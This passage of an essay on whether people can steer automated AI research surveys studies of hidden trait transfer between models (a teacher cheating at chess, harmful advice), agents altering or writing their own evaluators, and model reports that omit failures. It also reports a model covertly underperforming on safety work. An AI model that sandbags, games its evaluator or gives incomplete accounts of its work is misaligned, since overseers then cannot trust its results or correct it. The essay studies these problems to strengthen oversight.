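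Researchers also disagree about whether the effect would matter in ordinary training. Developers often fine-tune a model by training a small add-on, called a low-rank adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, and that it often depended on using the same standard instruction in training and testing. The researchers concluded that the effect was fragile and came from the adapters.

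Feng and colleagues corrected part of this conclusion. They agreed that training all the weights on about 25,800 sequences barely transferred a love of cats. The student trained this way named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time, compared with 87% for a student with the smallest adapter. But they found that more varied data also strengthened transfer, as did other limits on how far training can change a model. Engineers might have expected such limits to prevent unwanted changes. Tang and colleagues observed transfer in a small model even when they trained all its weights.

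Traits more worrying than a preference for cats can also transfer. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student model trained on the teacher's number sequences answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and none with men's. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. The students always showed the traits less strongly than their teachers, and the strength of the effect depended heavily on the training method.

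*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied teacher models that gave harmful advice. The teachers passed on this behavior most strongly when a model from their own family had written the training text, but the transfer was still substantial when a different model had written it.

A laboratory therefore can't rely on reading training data to control what the next model inherits, but it can choose which model writes the data. Google's translation team used Gemini to write examples for a model built on Gemma. Going by these experiments, an altered copy of Gemma would have been more likely to pass on an unwanted trait. A laboratory takes a greater risk if it repeatedly updates the same base model with data written by earlier versions of that model.

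It can also test the new model's behaviour, but Feng and colleagues warn that direct questions can miss most of the effect. Many of their student models named "Qwen", the model's own name, as their favourite animal, but still mentioned the teacher's animal when asked for a story. Testing the teacher is not enough either, because Tang and colleagues found that teachers with about equally strong preferences could pass them on to very different degrees.

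### Who judges the changes

If people no longer assess each change themselves, the research loop needs another evaluator to select changes. That evaluator largely determines the direction of the research, because the loop keeps whatever scores well.

Even a good evaluator makes mistakes, and a system that tries many changes will find them. Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 changes, of which 10 are improvements. The evaluator accepts nine of those 10, along with 1% of the other 990. The laboratory will keep about 19 changes, and about half will be worthless or harmful. This happens even if the system isn't trying to fool the evaluator. If the system can also alter the evaluator, the easiest way to raise its score may be to weaken the test.

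The software company Weco AI built a research agent, AIDE², that rewrites its own code under an evaluator it is not supposed to control. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's two loops. In the inner loop, an agent tries to improve programs for AI research tasks, guided by scores it can see. In the outer loop, another agent proposes changes to the first agent's code. The system then grades each revised agent on data hidden from that agent, with a fixed budget for every task. Under a fixed rule, it keeps a revision only if the grade beats the best so far.

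In eight days without human intervention, the system tried 99 rewrites and kept seven. The grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above the 0.749 of an agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, so its gains extended beyond its own test. All the improvements were in the code around the language models, whose weights did not change during the run.

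The agents also cheated less. On a separate set of programming tasks, Srikanth and colleagues measured how often an agent's apparent gain failed to carry over when they used its code in real training. The rate fell from 55% for the first agent to 32% for the last, compared with 39% for the engineers' agent. Although the grade had never measured this directly, the rate probably fell because hidden grades favored agents whose solutions really worked.

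But the separation was incomplete. One task's scoring program crashed on every test case if a single case failed. The final agent included a patch to prevent this and called it "a narrow, low-risk intervention". Srikanth and colleagues point out that the system repaired the broken evaluation when it could have exploited it. Still, the code being improved had affected how its own work was scored. Another system might use the same access to hide failures, so a laboratory should have a person approve even helpful repairs to an evaluator.

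The results were also hard to interpret. Srikanth and colleagues could not tell which parts of the final agent improved its performance. One new rule was meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but it never changed a choice when they replayed it on later runs. Someone who only read the code might have counted it as a safeguard. The researchers also tested whether an improved agent was better at improving agents, which would speed up the loop. Three runs led by the improved agent ended at an average grade of 0.780, and three led by the engineers' agent ended at 0.782, so the test was inconclusive.

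ReSI, a system for making language models safer, uses a stricter arrangement (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In each round, software attacks a model with harmful requests, tries different ways of training it to resist, and chooses the safest version that still follows instructions and doesn't refuse too many harmless requests. If no version passes those two checks, the loop stops. Only the model changes between rounds, while the search method and the tests stay fixed.

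The gate compares each version's abilities with those of the original model, not the previous version, so small losses cannot add up over many rounds to more than the limit. This protects only the abilities that the gate measures. The method reduced the average success rate of an attack not used in training from 86.01% to 31.45% across four models.

*SEAR* (2026) describes a robot agent whose evaluator went wrong. The agent had to practise without an outside judge, so it wrote its own program to detect whether it had placed an object correctly. It tuned the program on sixteen attempts that included only three failures, and in all three the object had not moved. The program later reported success on 699 attempts and was wrong about 91% of them. In 637 cases, the robot stopped without trying to grasp the object again. The agent saved the program's result in its memory as a fact, so the mistake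 carried over to every later session. The agent succeeded only 4.6% of the time, while two otherwise identical runs without that program reached 15.5% and 23.6%.

Such failures also occur outside robotics. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* (2026), agents wrote programs to play video games, along with their own tests of those programs. All 35 finished programs scored at least 0.70 on the agents' tests, but 15 played worse than random. Some agents found a good strategy but later removed it, and their tests changed to match the mistake.

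*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots that learn from experience. It recommends keeping the final check of success outside anything the improving system can change. It notes that if the same judge supplies both the training signal and the final score, the score cannot reveal the judge's systematic errors. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of such judges in robotics, explains that one error can affect the training data, the ranking of systems, the reward and the robot's actions at once, and look like a correct result in each.

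An evaluator can be wrong even if the research loop cannot alter it. *MedForge-RSI* (2026), about a system that detects fake medical images, reports a five-character bug in the program that decided which changes to accept. The bug made the old and new versions always tie, so every proposed change passed. This reduced the system's final accuracy by 17.5 percentage points. The main evaluation used different code, so its scores remained correct and did not reveal that the acceptance test had failed.

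Evaluators also need updating as systems improve. Luo and colleagues give the example of a robot learning to pick things up. At first, the test only needs to check whether the object leaves the table. A more capable robot may lift objects quickly but squeeze them hard enough to damage them, so the test also needs to measure force. Somebody has to decide whether such a change measures the original goal better or replaces it with a different one.

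People can make these decisions without joining the research loop. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), nobody intervened during a run, but people changed the rules between runs. For instance, after the robot's perception system failed during one test, they decided to count the affected attempts as inconclusive and rechecked all earlier results under the new rule. This is close to what Drexler meant by guidance. It works because each run ends, which gives people time to think before the next.

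### Whether people can see enough

People outside the loop also need accurate information to guide the research, and they get much of their information from the AI systems that do the work. Owen and Bye found that the models' write-ups in Epoch's test left out that the methods were unhelpful, already known, or both, although nothing in them was directly untrue. They concluded that a person would have to check all the models' research carefully, which would cancel much of the benefit of automating it.

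Two findings from late 2026 make this problem more serious. In November, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that one of its models had done weaker work on some safety research without disclosing it. In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that people are finding it harder to oversee the most advanced models.

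Weak safety research would be particularly harmful to people's ability to steer AI research, because they need its results to decide whether to trust the next model. If a model does poor work on a monitoring tool, the laboratory may still believe the tool is the best available and use it to supervise that model's successors.

People can still check a sample of the reports. Suppose one report in twenty overstates its result. If reviewers repeat 60 randomly chosen experiments, they have about a 95% chance (1 − 0.95⁶⁰) of finding at least one overstated result. That chance is practically the same whether the laboratory produced 6,000 reports or 60,000, so sampling can keep up with much faster research.

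A sample mainly shows how common a problem is. With 60,000 reports, about 3,000 would be overstated, and the reviewers would have found around three of them. They could stop the research and investigate, but they could not safely build on the other reports in the meantime. The method also works only if someone other than the original system repeats the experiments, and only for faults that repetition would expose. If a model did a task badly when it could have done it well, repeating its experiment would give the same poor result.

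### Which kinds of guidance survive

People still seem able to make the decisions that come before the research starts or between runs. They can choose the problem, define success, decide which model writes the training data for another, and set limits that no new version may exceed. None of this requires them to work as fast as the AI. They can also refuse to release a model, whatever its evaluator reports. These powers are useful only if the laboratory protects the evaluator and is willing to stop when the checks fail.

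Human approval of individual experiments is less likely to last, because it takes time in every research cycle and, on well-defined problems, the experts may now be less efficient than the system they supervise. Reading training data still helps people find obvious faults, but it cannot show everything a successor will inherit. An AI system's own account of its research is weak evidence when nobody has repeated any of the work.

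The hardest case is judging which problems matter. People appear to be better at this than AI systems for now, but they may lose the skill if they stop doing research themselves. The experiments so far cannot settle this, because they lasted days or weeks, and people with recent research experience designed them.

A more direct test would compare two groups of researchers overseeing the same automated project for a year. One group would take part in the experiments, while the other would only set objectives, inspect results and watch for problems. The organisers would secretly introduce known faults, such as an evaluator that accepts bad changes, a teacher model with an unwanted preference, or a report that hides failed runs. They would record how many faults each group found and how much research had built on each fault by the time it was found. Halfway through, both groups would change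 the project's goal, and the organisers would measure whether the research changed direction.

If the outside group did nearly as well all year, that would be good evidence for Drexler's claim that people can stop participating in the research without losing control of it. If the group did well at first and then fell behind, laboratories would need to keep some people doing research by hand, even when AI could do it faster.
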